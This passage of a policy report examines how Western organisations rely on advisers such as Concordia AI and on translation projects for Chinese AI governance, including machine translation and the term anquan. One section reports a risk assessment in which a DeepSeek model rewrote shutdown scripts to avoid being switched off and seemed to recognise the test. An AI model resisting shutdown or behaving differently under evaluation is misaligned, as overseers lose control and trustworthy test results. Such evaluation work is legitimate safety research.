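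The newsletter is much faster. Concordia's brief on version 3.0 of TC260's framework came out nine days after the framework, just before the Washington summit. The Carnegie study of CnAISDA took four months. The study has far more depth, but an organisation preparing for the summit could have used only the brief.

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, and its services include consulting. The Chinese developer DeepSeek paid for Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia tested the model's usefulness for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful manipulation, as well as its capacity to escape human control. It ran the tests with and without added guardrails, and compared the model with its predecessor and three competitors, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

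The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best models in all five areas. However, without guardrails it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. Its safety scores also fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to its protections. Concordia warned that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test, which makes the 40 per cent figure hard to interpret.

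The Oxford China Policy Lab works from Britain, under British law. It briefs diplomats and has given evidence to Parliament. Parliamentary committees normally publish written evidence, so other specialists can challenge it, but they can't check a private briefing. The lab doesn't depend on Beijing's goodwill to operate, although its researchers may need visas and interviews, but it has no seat on a Chinese standards committee. By contrast, the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety set their own agenda and don't answer clients' questions. A statement on red lines would be little help to a funder deciding whether to support a particular laboratory.

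### Chinese law and official goodwill

An adviser in Beijing has to consider what it can safely tell foreigners. In 2023 China's legislature widened the counter-espionage law to cover documents and data that bear on national security, a category with no clear limits. An adviser that sits on standards committees also risks losing invitations. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and warns that the search for common ground can hide these constraints. It also argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

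Concordia AI's published work is the best reply to doubts about its candour. In a report that a leading Chinese company had paid for, it published the finding that the company's model resisted being shut down. Its *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a government arms control paper failed to address several kinds of AI misuse, and that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

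These examples show that Concordia can criticise a company and point out a gap in a policy document, but not that it could criticise the party leadership. Its review of 2024 mentions that TC260's tests look for content that violates "core socialist values", but lists this as a domestic concern and offers no opinion on it. The five areas in the DeepSeek assessment don't include political censorship, as one would expect of a study of catastrophic risks. A reader who knew China only through these publications would learn that censorship rules exist, but little about how they affect people.

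A client can allow for this by choosing what to ask Concordia. Concordia is well placed to say what a standard requires, which scientists work on loss of control and how a model performed in a test. For questions about surveillance, the military use of AI or whether a Politburo member means what he says, the client should ask someone who risks less by answering. It can also treat Concordia's silence on such a subject as missing information rather than a sign that there is nothing to report.

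### The same few people

GovAI, an Oxford institute, the Partnership on AI, OpenAI and a UN advisory body have all drawn on Tse or Ng, and DigiChina lists Zhou. Elmgren and Guest used Concordia's work when searching for counterparts. If Concordia gets something wrong, several Western reports could repeat the mistake and seem to confirm one another.

Concordia's counts of safety papers carry this risk, because they depend on which papers it regards as being about "frontier" safety, and competent people could disagree about that. Few others have counted, so a writer who wants a number will probably use Concordia's. But Concordia publishes its database with a guide to the method, so anyone who reads the papers can recount them. It also publishes a database of Chinese governance documents. Clients can't check an adviser's work in this way if the adviser gives them only conclusions.

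Concentration causes a more practical problem when news breaks. Before the September 2026 summit, many organisations wanted the same few people to explain the same framework in the same week. A staff specialist answers their employer first, but an outside adviser may put a large client or a government ahead of a six-person non-profit, which can do little about it.

The field is less concentrated than it was. Three contributors to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis also went to the 2026 Shanghai conference, and they wrote *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* with a fourth analyst (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues). They cover computing power, data and commercial use as well as safety, and they do not work for Concordia. Consulting them would make a client less dependent on one organisation, though they heard many of the same public speeches.

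### A leaning towards cooperation

Concordia exists partly to promote international cooperation, so it has a reason to find that cooperation is possible. Ng opened the Carnegie Council podcast by disagreeing with influential people who say that China does not care about AI risk, and Tse wrote an article for *Time* titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." Both may be right, but an adviser can say only accurate things and still mislead by leaving others out. Some Americans suspected Soviet émigrés of selecting evidence in this way to support the opposite conclusion.

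Company promises show how selection might work. In its review of 2024, Concordia reported that 17 Chinese companies had signed a set of AI safety commitments and that details of their implementation remained unclear. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, later examined safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and nine of those had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

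Chinese companies publish less about dangerous capabilities than the commitments suggest, but they face more compulsory testing than SemiAnalysis's 3.6 per cent figure suggests. A client would need both sources, and some knowledge of China's registration system, to see this. The SemiAnalysis figure doesn't show that the companies hardly test their models, because they can test in private and a Chinese chatbot developer must give regulators access to a model before release. Concordia counted 238 systems that registered through this process in 2024. Those tests mostly concern political content, discrimination and other domestic worries, so they provide little evidence about catastrophic risk.

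Concordia AI's writing is more guarded than its mission might suggest. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 Shanghai conference said it was unclear how a new government action plan would be implemented, and called the plans for a global AI cooperation organisation vague. An adviser that only wanted to promote cooperation would have left this out. The wish to promote cooperation probably affects the choice of subjects more than the reporting of facts, and an opinion article more than a newsletter that specialists read every fortnight.

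### Clients who cannot judge the advice

The host of *The Cognitive Revolution* said he had never been to China and claimed no expertise in its culture, politics or society. He also called his conversation with Tse one of the most thorough overviews of Chinese AI governance available. He concluded that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who uses claims about China to justify reckless plans. That conclusion may be right, but a listener who knows little about China cannot judge whether an overview is thorough or just well delivered.

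People also rely on doctors and lawyers whom they cannot judge, but those professions have examinations, licences and negligence suits. Advisers on China have no such system, so a client has to look for other evidence. With the help of someone who reads Chinese, it can trace three claims in a report to the Chinese documents behind them. It can also ask what would change the adviser's mind. Both checks are easier for staff who already know a little about China.

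### Safeguards, step by step

Suppose a funder is considering a grant to a Chinese university laboratory for research on keeping AI under human control, and wants an adviser's opinion.

Work with an outside adviser should begin with a written scope. The scope should set out specific questions, such as who controls a laboratory's budget, whether it does military work, what it has published on the subject, and whether an American funder could legally support it. If the organisation only asks "What do you think of this laboratory?", the adviser can easily give a pleasant answer. The scope should also name the sources the adviser will use and the subjects the adviser cannot discuss. The organisation should never ask for confidential government information, which could put the adviser in danger. It should agree the fee before the work starts, so that the adviser is paid the same whether the findings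 are encouraging or not.

The terms of the DeepSeek assessment are a good model. The parties agreed a payment in advance that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. But DeepSeek chose to commission the study, and a company that expected very bad results might not have done so. *Support us*, by the research group Epoch AI, sets out similar conditions for the group's partnerships. Epoch AI prioritises work it can publish and asks whether it will have full editorial independence, though it accepts exceptions such as sensitive advice to governments.

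The funder should then ask the adviser to disclose its income and ties, including recent clients, seats on official committees, affiliate posts, and any dealings with the laboratory or its rivals. A general statement of independence is not enough, because the ties that matter depend on the question. Concordia wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director has spoken at Concordia's forums. That connection has little bearing on how Concordia reads a cabinet document, but it is directly relevant to whether a foreign institute should choose the laboratory as a partner, and anyone who publishes Concordia's opinion on that should mention it. The opinion still has value, since an organisation that has worked with the laboratory also knows it better than most.

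The funder should next consult a second adviser with different ties, chosen for their position rather than because they are known to hold the opposite view. One day of this person's time may be enough. If the main adviser works in Beijing, the second could be a scholar in Taipei or a former official in Washington who has no Chinese clients, though either will have leanings of their own. The funder should put the same questions to each adviser separately and ask where each answer comes from. If both cite Concordia's database, the funder has only one source. If they disagree, the funder should identify the fact in dispute, such as whether the laboratory has a defence contract, and spend the remaining money on settling it.

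Finally, the funder should ask for predictions and keep a record of them. Concordia ended each part of its 2024 review with an outlook for 2025, which can now be checked. It expected Chinese safety research to keep its momentum and perhaps speed up. It had counted 18 papers a month in 2024, and its later counts were around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The projection was right, but only a fall would have proved it wrong, and Concordia did the counting itself.

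The same review said that China had no national AI safety institute, and its projections did not mention that one might appear. CnAISDA launched within weeks. Elmgren and Guest, working for a Western think tank, had at least foreseen its form. Concordia may have heard of the plan and been unable to publish it, but readers still would not have learned of it from the review.

A useful prediction has a date, a probability and a test that the adviser and client accept beforehand. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* names a basic security framework as the most likely of eight proposed standards for AI agents to appear first. A client could turn that into a forecast by asking Concordia for a date and a probability.

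Ten such forecasts would not prove much, because someone answering yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get seven or more right about one time in six. Over several years and several dozen questions, the record becomes more informative, and it stays with the organisation when the adviser moves on. The adviser's explanations may be useful sooner. An adviser who expected a standard in March and saw it arrive in October can say which committee held it up, and the organisation learns something about how Chinese rules get made.

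## The case for shared translations and briefings

One good translation can serve every organisation, whereas an adviser's answer usually stays with the client who paid for it. Suppose a translator needs ten working days to translate a long Chinese standard into English and annotate it. If twenty think tanks each commissioned their own version, the work would take 200 days in total. If one of them published its version, the other 19 could save 190 of those days, and readers at all 20 would be looking for mistakes in the same text.

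Most people who work on AI governance don't need a career in China studies. A lawyer who compares licensing rules across countries might cite three Chinese documents a year. The lawyer has to know what those documents are, whether they are binding and how far to trust the English wording. A page of notes from someone competent can supply that without the lawyer spending 2,200 hours in Mandarin classes.

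Shared translations are hard to fund because each of the 20 think tanks does best if another one pays. Together, they will probably produce fewer translations than they would all like.

### Ding's asymmetry argument

Jeffrey Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the best-known argument for translation in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019). When DeepMind announced a breakthrough or a Western newspaper ran an opinion piece by the scientist Fei-Fei Li, Chinese outlets translated and analysed it within a day or two. Ding also wrote in MIT Technology Review that most Chinese researchers can read English but "the reverse is not true" (quoted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence*, 2019).

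Ding thought this ignorance helped explain why Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI. English headlines presented Tencent as an AI giant. But in a Chinese essay based on interviews with Tencent insiders, the investment writer Li Guofei wrote that the company's departments treated customer data as their private property and that very few of its engineers worked only on improving algorithms. English readers could hardly learn this until somebody translated the essay.

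Ding attributed the speed of Chinese outlets to a growing and fiercely competitive technology press. Translation from Chinese seems to attract much less commercial money. Ding asks readers of his newsletter, ChinAI, for voluntary subscriptions but sends the same content to those who don't pay. Interpret: China, a translation archive in Washington, started in 2022 with grants from two foundations, according to CSIS, the think tank that runs it.

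Chinese outlets cover Western essays on AI quickly, but they leave things out. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. One popular account summarised an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after he published it. But only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned US–China competition, a central theme of all four essays. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and a financial news provider published nearly all of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. The GovAI fellow who wrote the paper thought that editors had probably made these cuts themselves, without instructions from the state. An English-language service should try to match this speed, but it would be much less useful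 if it also left out material that was awkward for its own side.

### Proposals for a public translation centre

A government could pay for translations that no single think tank will fund. In April 2024 three members of Congress, from both parties, proposed a federally funded centre to publish translations of speeches, proclamations and other documents from China, Russia and elsewhere (Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, *Castro, Gallagher, Baldwin Introduce Open Translation Center Act*, 2024). Their bill cites as its precedent the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, whose translations diplomats, journalists and academics used during the Cold War (U.S. Congress, *Open Translation Center Act*). A press release for a closely related bill says that the only well-funded translators of such material now work inside American intelligence, where the public can see little of what they produce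 (Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin, *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research*).

The House bill went to the Committee on Foreign Affairs the day it was introduced and got no further, according to the bill tracker in FOAC-PAC's *Proposed laws*. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no successor seems to have appeared.

Lyle Morris, a former RAND and Defense Department analyst, revived the idea in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (2026). He suggests making the work of the old service's successor public again, perhaps through the Library of Congress. But a centre could not translate texts it cannot obtain, and his article shows that the Chinese military has withdrawn several journals and newspapers from outside readers, and that the only authoritative textbook on how it would fight a campaign dates from 2006. AI rules are easier to obtain,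 because regulators want companies to read them.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a private organisation, is doing part of this work. It says it is using AI to translate 10,000 Chinese government texts, many of them available only in hard copy, and that it planned to release the first 1,000 volumes free in spring 2026. The translations should help people who study the Chinese Communist Party over many years, but not those who need recent documents, such as a draft standard published last week.

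### Comparing the translation projects

For current material, English readers depend on smaller projects. In round-up issues of ChinAI such as *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, Ding previews ten recent articles and later translates the one his readers choose. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, has a translation team led by Ben Murphy, who spent 14 years at the CIA, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*. Murphy alone decides what goes into a public glossary of more than 15,000 specialised Chinese terms, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the glossary. That keeps the terms consistent, though a mistake he makes could spread to everyone who uses the glossary.

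Scout, a service from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), offers summaries of Chinese articles instead of full translations. According to ETO's *Documentation* for Scout, a machine-learning model drafts each summary, one editor checks it against the Chinese article, and a second editor reviews the result. ETO advises users to cite the original article, never the summary.

The publisher of Palladium magazine founded the Center for Strategic Translation in November 2022. Palladium's *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation* (2022) argued that many of the old tools for understanding communist politics had stopped working under Xi Jinping, just as interest in China was growing. The center wrote introductions and commentaries for readers with no background in Chinese politics. China Law Translate, run by the Yale legal scholar Jeremy Daum, focuses on legal texts, and Stanford's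 DigiChina focuses on technology policy.

| Project | What it selects | What it adds | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinAI | Articles from Chinese media and think tanks on AI | Short previews and a note on each outlet | Mid-2026 |
| DigiChina | Technology policy documents and events | Forums in which several specialists give their readings | May 2026 |
| CSET translations | Plans, draft rules and other official texts on technology | A glossary and short posts on related translations | Mid-2026 |
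| ETO Scout | Articles from 13 Chinese sources | Summaries, topic tags and links to the originals | Mid-2026 |
| Interpret: China | Speeches, articles and policy documents, mostly on foreign policy, security and the economy | A note on the author or the occasion | Spring 2026 |
| China Law Translate | Laws, regulations and drafts | Comparisons of drafts with final texts | Unclear for 2026 |
| Center for Strategic Translation | Documents of historic or strategic value | Introductions, glossaries and commentaries | Unclear for 2026 |

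Tanner Greer, who founded the Center for Strategic Translation, is now deputy director of the Council on Foreign Relations project, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Tanner Greer*. The translation center's work may therefore have moved there with him.

Full translations can be slow to reach readers. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) includes CSET's translation of draft rules on AI ethics reviews among its editors' picks for May to July 2026. It dates the draft to August 2025, at least nine months earlier. CSET may have published the translation some time before ETO picked it, but a group that wanted to follow the draft while officials were still revising it would have done better with a newsletter such as Concordia AI's.

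### The China and AI reference list

Newcomers still have to know which translations to read first. The *China x AI Reference List*, which grew out of the China & Global Priorities Group's discussion course, is the main attempt to help. Gabriel Wagner, Saad Siddiqui, Sarah Godek and Sarah Weiler compiled it as volunteers. They published the first version in February 2024 and date their latest update to June 2025.

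The four describe themselves as non-Chinese people with backgrounds in China studies. They spent several hours collecting readings and checking their style, content and methods, and left out the obviously poor ones. This vetting was light, and they say they don't endorse everything on the list. Oliver Guest, Jason Zhou and Ding commented on drafts. Ding also called the first version a must-read in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*. Since Wagner and Zhou both work at Concordia AI, the list comes from the same small circle as much of the other work on the subject.

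Its comments may be more useful than its links. One is about a 2022 CSET report on China's advanced AI research, which implies that China wants human-level AI in order to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. The compilers reply that the policies in question look more commercial on a closer reading. They also think the report misdescribes some large laboratories' research.

Another comment is about a South China Morning Post story that linked Baidu's AI to the Chinese military and was followed by a sharp fall in Baidu's share price. The list includes a rebuttal, with a note that the rebuttal's publisher has close ties to the party-state but that its argument still has some merit. A reader given only the links would have had two contradictory articles and no guidance on how to weigh them.

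Besides warning readers who don't know Chinese, the compilers point out that the field is hard even for people who read the language and have lived in China. They also advise caution with any source that claims "China does X", because Chinese officials, agencies and companies want different things.

### Three texts that outsiders confuse

Suppose a researcher has an afternoon to write a paragraph on what Chinese law requires of AI that might escape human control. They search and find three English texts with similar titles.

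The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are binding. The CAC and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. The measures mandate security assessments and the filing of algorithms, as 80,000 Hours notes, and those duties fall on services that could sway or mobilise the public. Companies must also respect personal information and intellectual property in training data, and keep banned political content out of what their models produce. The measures contain nothing about models escaping human control. A generalist needs only this:

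> Seven Chinese agencies issued these binding rules for public generative AI services in 2023. They are a suitable source on registration and content control, but not on catastrophic risk.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, does cover the researcher's subject. 80,000 Hours reports that it acknowledges the loss of human control as a serious threat, along with the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like version 3.0, it is guidance with no mandatory force, though it has influenced later technical standards. The briefing would be:

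A standards committee under China's internet regulator wrote this non-binding guidance, which lists loss of control among its risks. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, so version 2.0 is now a source only for the committee's views in 2025.

Only the last text has "law" in its title, and it has no legal force at all. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and a group of fellow scholars published a model Artificial Intelligence Law in 2023 and revised it in 2024 and 2025. The first version would have required a permit to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list" of riskier uses. A real AI law would rank above the agencies' 2023 measures. China's State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans became vaguer, and by the end of 2025 it did not seem to be an urgent priority, according to Concordia AI. A different group of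 scholars, led by Zhang Linghan, has a rival draft. The generalist should receive:

> Legal scholars wrote this proposal, and it is not a government bill. It is a useful source on the debate among Chinese scholars, but writers would need to check the legislature's current plan before saying that an AI law is on its way.

Zhou has also argued, in a journal essay, that the State Council should have the power to suspend dangerous AI development once China has a comprehensive law. A hurried researcher could easily write that "China's AI law lets the government halt AI that may escape human control". No such law exists. The sentence combines the legal force of the 2023 measures, the subject of the framework, the title of the scholars' draft and an idea from Zhou's essay.

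### The parts of a good briefing

The researcher's mistake suggests what a briefing has to contain. For Framework 2.0, a fuller version might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | TC260, September 2025, with a link to the Chinese text |
| Authority | Guidance from a standards committee, with no mandatory force |
| Translation notes | *Anquan* covers both safety and security |
| Confidence | High on its legal status, moderate on its influence over later standards |
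| Expiry date | Expired on 14 September 2026, when TC260 released version 3.0 |

The link lets someone who reads Chinese check the briefing later. The entry on authority can be a single well-chosen clause. In a note on an article about American policy towards Venezuela, CSIS's *Translation Tag* identifies the writer's institute as a bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. Without that note, a reader who saw only the word "researcher" would probably have assumed the writer was a professor.

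Translation notes should cover legal terms that look like ordinary English. The 2023 measures are binding even though their title calls them "interim". Ding explains in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023) that Chinese officials use "public opinion properties" as a term of art. The phrase helps determine which services carry the heaviest duties.

To state their confidence clearly, analysts need to separate what a document contains from what they think it means. Concordia AI's newsletter does this by dividing many of its entries into background, content and implications. In November 2025 the Chinese government published an arms control paper that covered military AI and warned that AI was adding to chemical risks. Concordia noted that the paper's sections on biological and nuclear issues did not mention risks from AI. It suggested that the government may have singled out chemical risks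 to draw attention to a chemical safety workshop it had just helped to host. Without this explanation, readers might have thought that Beijing had dismissed AI's biological and nuclear risks.

An expiry date is especially important for briefings on draft rules. The CAC's draft generative AI measures, published in April 2023, would have required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate and objective. Some observers thought this could cripple Chinese laboratories. Ding pointed out that officials often soften drafts and expected them to do so here. The final version, published in July, required companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and objectivity, which is much easier, so any briefing on the April text was out of date within three months.

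Reading many such briefings won't teach someone to judge the next document. The Loop's *Lost in translation* argues that Western governments misjudged the scale of internment in Xinjiang, Beijing's resolve over Hong Kong and its drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, although Chinese sources had long pointed to all three. More translations might not have helped if the people in charge didn't know which ones to take seriously. The Center for Strategic Translation seems to have recognised the same problem, since it planned seminars from summer 2024 to teach journalists, students and government analysts how to read party documents. A good briefing is probably enough, though, for a lawyer who makes three citations a year.

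### Who chooses the texts

Accurate translations can still mislead if the translator chooses only alarming texts, or only reassuring ones. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* compares 335 Chinese texts in Interpret: China with their English versions. It attributes the archive's slant more to how documents were selected and framed than to differences in wording. The archive repeatedly presents China in terms of security competition and economic development, with surges of material around Taiwan and military tension. Much of this is to be expected from a security think tank. The study cannot show how far the archive departs from Chinese debate as a whole, because nobody has a complete record of that debate.

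The choice of what to translate can also reassure readers. Concordia AI's database of Chinese scientists' views on AI safety had about one translated article for each of ten scientists when the reference list's compilers described it. It shows that eminent Chinese scientists worry about AI, but not how common the worry is, because a scientist who finds the subject silly is unlikely to be included. Ding's early choices were reassuring in a different way. In 2019 he used Chinese articles to show that Tencent and others were weaker than Americans feared, which was a useful correction at the time. But in mid-2026 ETO's editors picked a report that DeepSeek's V4 model performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on many tasks, so a reader who still relied on the 2019 articles would now underestimate Chinese companies.

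Sensible selection rules can also leave gaps. Scout's editors screen out articles that only summarise foreign technology news, since English readers learn little about Chinese technology from them. Scout's 13 sources also do not include AI Era and Synced, which AI Frontiers rated among the best outlets on Western safety essays. Someone who used Scout to find out whether Chinese readers had heard of loss of control would therefore miss much of the evidence. Of the 29 editors' picks for May to July 2026, 14 came from one electronics portal, and only the draft ethics rules dealt directly with AI that could endanger people.

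The projects have tried several remedies. CSIS has an advisory board of 23 specialists and publishes its selection criteria, which include whether a text gives the official line or a new argument and whether it shows the range of debate. The criteria are good, but the archive still had its slant, perhaps because people who work on security tend to find security documents important. ETO warns that Scout does not represent Chinese writing as a whole and should not be used for statistics, but the warning is in the documentation and many users will see only the summaries. DigiChina's forums present several specialists' readings of the same event, which helps readers interpret the event but does not address how events are chosen.

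Ding lets his readers help choose what he translates. In the mid-2026 round-up he described a CAICT safety test of AI agents as worth following closely, but the two readers who voted in the comments both preferred an article on companion robots and an essay on the ambitions of American AI companies. Others may have voted by email, and paying subscribers' votes count for more. Readers seem likely to vote for what interests them, which may not be what an AI governance organisation should know. But Ding publishes all ten previews before the vote, so anyone can see the alternatives to the winner and ask a Chinese speaker to read the safety test instead.

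## Can machine translation replace language skills and time in China?

Readers who know no Chinese have relied on people who do to choose, translate and explain the sources used in briefings. Language models can now do much of this work, but people in AI governance disagree about how much. Some think generalists can research Chinese AI from abroad, because the models translate Chinese well and most of the evidence is published. Others think that choosing, checking and interpreting sources still requires people who read Chinese fluently and have lived in China.

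Both sides use the models, but they disagree about whether someone who doesn't know Chinese would notice when a model missed or distorted something important. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), podcast host Jordan Schneider illustrates the tools' appeal. He says that anyone can now ask ChatGPT what is in the Chinese military's newspaper, and that he can build charts in two hours that once seemed to need a team like CSET's.

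The second position also combines language skills with time in China, but some people have only one of these. Someone who grew up speaking Mandarin in Toronto may never have lived in China, and graduates of Beijing's English-taught master's programmes may not read Chinese. Most of the evidence is about language, with very little about residence.

### Finding sources

Job advertisements suit remote research because they are public and companies write them for applicants rather than foreign analysts. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Of the postings that gave a location, 93 per cent listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. One ByteDance posting called for work with Nvidia's software, and another favoured applicants who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and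 Cambricon.

The Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at leading American laboratories. When the researchers counted only postings that stated a figure, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years, which cut the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1. A generalist could catch a problem like this without knowing Chinese. The postings did not show how much computing power the companies had, or how much of it they rented abroad.

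The GovAI fellow's study in AI Frontiers, on Chinese coverage of Western AI essays, also used online sources. It found that 85 per cent of the Chinese sources took no position on the essay they described. The share that mentioned US–China competition ranged from 60 per cent for "AI 2027", a scenario about a race to superintelligence, to 18 per cent for Dario Amodei's essay.

Neither publication states whether its authors know Chinese or how much of the reading they did by machine. Wu and colleagues took experience requirements from both Chinese and English text and preferred the Chinese figure where both appeared, which a program could do. They also note that one DeepSeek posting contains enough English for people who don't read Chinese to follow it. The GovAI fellow got the idea and detailed notes from a supervisor, Oliver Guest, and comments from Karson Elmgren. Guest and Elmgren had already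 searched Chinese sources together for their report on safety institutes. The two studies show that remote research can produce useful results, but they don't show that generalists can produce them alone.

Both studies also began with a known list of companies or essays. It is harder to look for something that one doesn't expect to exist. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that people who don't read Chinese sometimes assume China has no debate about AI risk. The defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing in 2025 of a "suspicion" that no such conversation was going on there. Yet Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and in 2021 co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence. A language model could probably have found and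 translated both texts if someone had asked it to.

The best argument for machine searches is the amount of material. Xinhua publishes some 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages, according to a 2026 article in The Loop from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The article accepts that analysts need AI to sort all this. But when an agency relies on a model for sorting, nobody reads what the model filters out, and if analysts without Mandarin all use the same tools, they will all miss the same things. The article concludes that machine sorting makes Mandarin speakers more necessary. That is plausible, but the article gives no case of a tool that missed an important document, and fluent readers miss documents too.

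The choice of model also matters. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. DeepSeek-R1's answers contained more of the Chinese state's framing, especially when the questions were in Simplified Chinese. Both models are now old, but it is still worth checking one model's summary of the Chinese press against another's.

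CSET combines the two approaches. Helen Toner, its interim executive director at the time, told ChinaTalk that the team had used language models to parse about 2,800 of the Chinese military's AI contracts. CSET also has China specialists throughout its staff, who can tell when a result looks odd.

A fairly cheap trial could show how much specialists who read Chinese fluently add to a search. Three groups would each get two days to find Chinese statements on, say, the loss of control over AI: generalists with language models, specialists with language models, and specialists without them. Judges would then count the important statements each group had missed, without knowing which group had found which.

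### Translating them

Machine translation of Chinese is now good enough that ordinary tests hardly separate the best systems. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 22 systems on 10,000 difficult pairs of Chinese and English passages from 12 fields, translating in both directions. Another language model graded the translations out of 100. Legal passages averaged almost 92, but the systems used the expected legal term only 59 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for military passages were 88 and 54 per cent.

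The figures for terms understate the systems' accuracy, because a correct synonym counts as a miss and the average includes small, weak models. Even so, the best system reached only about 65 per cent across all fields. A missing term can matter a great deal in a regulation. For example, a lawyer who reads a smooth paraphrase of "public opinion properties" may not realise the original is a term of art.

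Translations of political text show a similar gap between fluency and accuracy. He and Ghassemiazghandi's *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation* (December 2025) tested ChatGPT on 100 passages from the Chinese government's 2023 work report, an annual statement of policy. Three experienced translators gave the English 5.53 out of six for fluency and coherence but 4.43 for cultural and ideological accuracy, partly because ChatGPT replaced specific political terms with generic ones. Readers who don't know Chinese can judge only the fluency, so they are likely to trust such a translation too much.

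The automatic scores in the same study were low, but this is weak evidence that the translations were poor. The scores measure how many words and phrases a translation shares with the official English version, so a good translation that uses different words scores lower.

Other results are more encouraging. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) reports that models that reason before they answer are better at resolving ambiguities in Chinese and finding the right English term. In *TransLaw* (2025), ten certified legal translators assessed translations of Hong Kong court judgments. The official human versions were still better in coherence and style, which matter less to a policy researcher than accurate legal meaning. But those translations were from English into Chinese, so they are weak evidence of how well models translate Chinese regulations into English. Developers have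 also released stronger models since most of these tests, so current systems probably do better.

Machine translation can even let a generalist avoid relying on the English versions of official statements that Beijing prepares for foreigners, which can be misleading. Sabine Mokry compared the Chinese and English versions of 91 Chinese foreign policy statements. The Loop reports that in 70 per cent of the substantive differences between the versions, the Chinese text signalled more "illegitimate ambitions". A researcher can have a model translate the Chinese original and list where it differs from the official English.

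A generalist can usually rely on a good model for a first reading. Someone who reads Chinese should still check any sentence that a paper quotes or relies on for a legal claim. Researchers could test whether this check is worthwhile by planting errors, such as "may" in place of "must", in some translations of clauses too recent for the models to have seen in training. Fluent readers and generalists using a second model would then separately look for the errors. If the generalists found as many as the fluent readers, the case for a fluent checker would be much weaker.

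### Interpreting *anquan*

*Anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", so a translation can be accurate word for word and still mislead the reader. The 2023 work report lists three requirements that the government had acted on, and the last is 发展要安全, literally "development must be *anquan*". A machine could translate this as "development must be safe", which sounds like a call for fewer factory accidents. He and Ghassemiazghandi reproduce the official translation, "ensuring security in development". "Security" is the better choice because the word here describes the condition of the whole country.

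The second sentence comes from the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting in July 2024, where the party promised to 建立人工智能安全监管制度. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the English as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese puts the nouns in a row: artificial intelligence, *anquan*, supervision, system. The supervision could be meant to stop AI from harming people, to protect AI systems from attackers, or to protect the party-state from what AI produces. English readers of "the safety of artificial intelligence" will probably think only of the first meaning.

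The context helps a little. The same sentence begins with cybersecurity, whose Chinese name also contains *anquan*, and the sentences before it cover workplace accidents, food, medicines and biosecurity. A generalist could learn this by translating the whole paragraph instead of one line.

Human translators have not settled on one English term for *anquan* either. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper calls the subject "AI security". China Media Project notes that the English version of the pledge signed by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024 uses "AI safety and security". Someone who searches translations for "AI safety" will therefore miss part of the discussion. A simple remedy is to tell the model to leave *anquan* untranslated.

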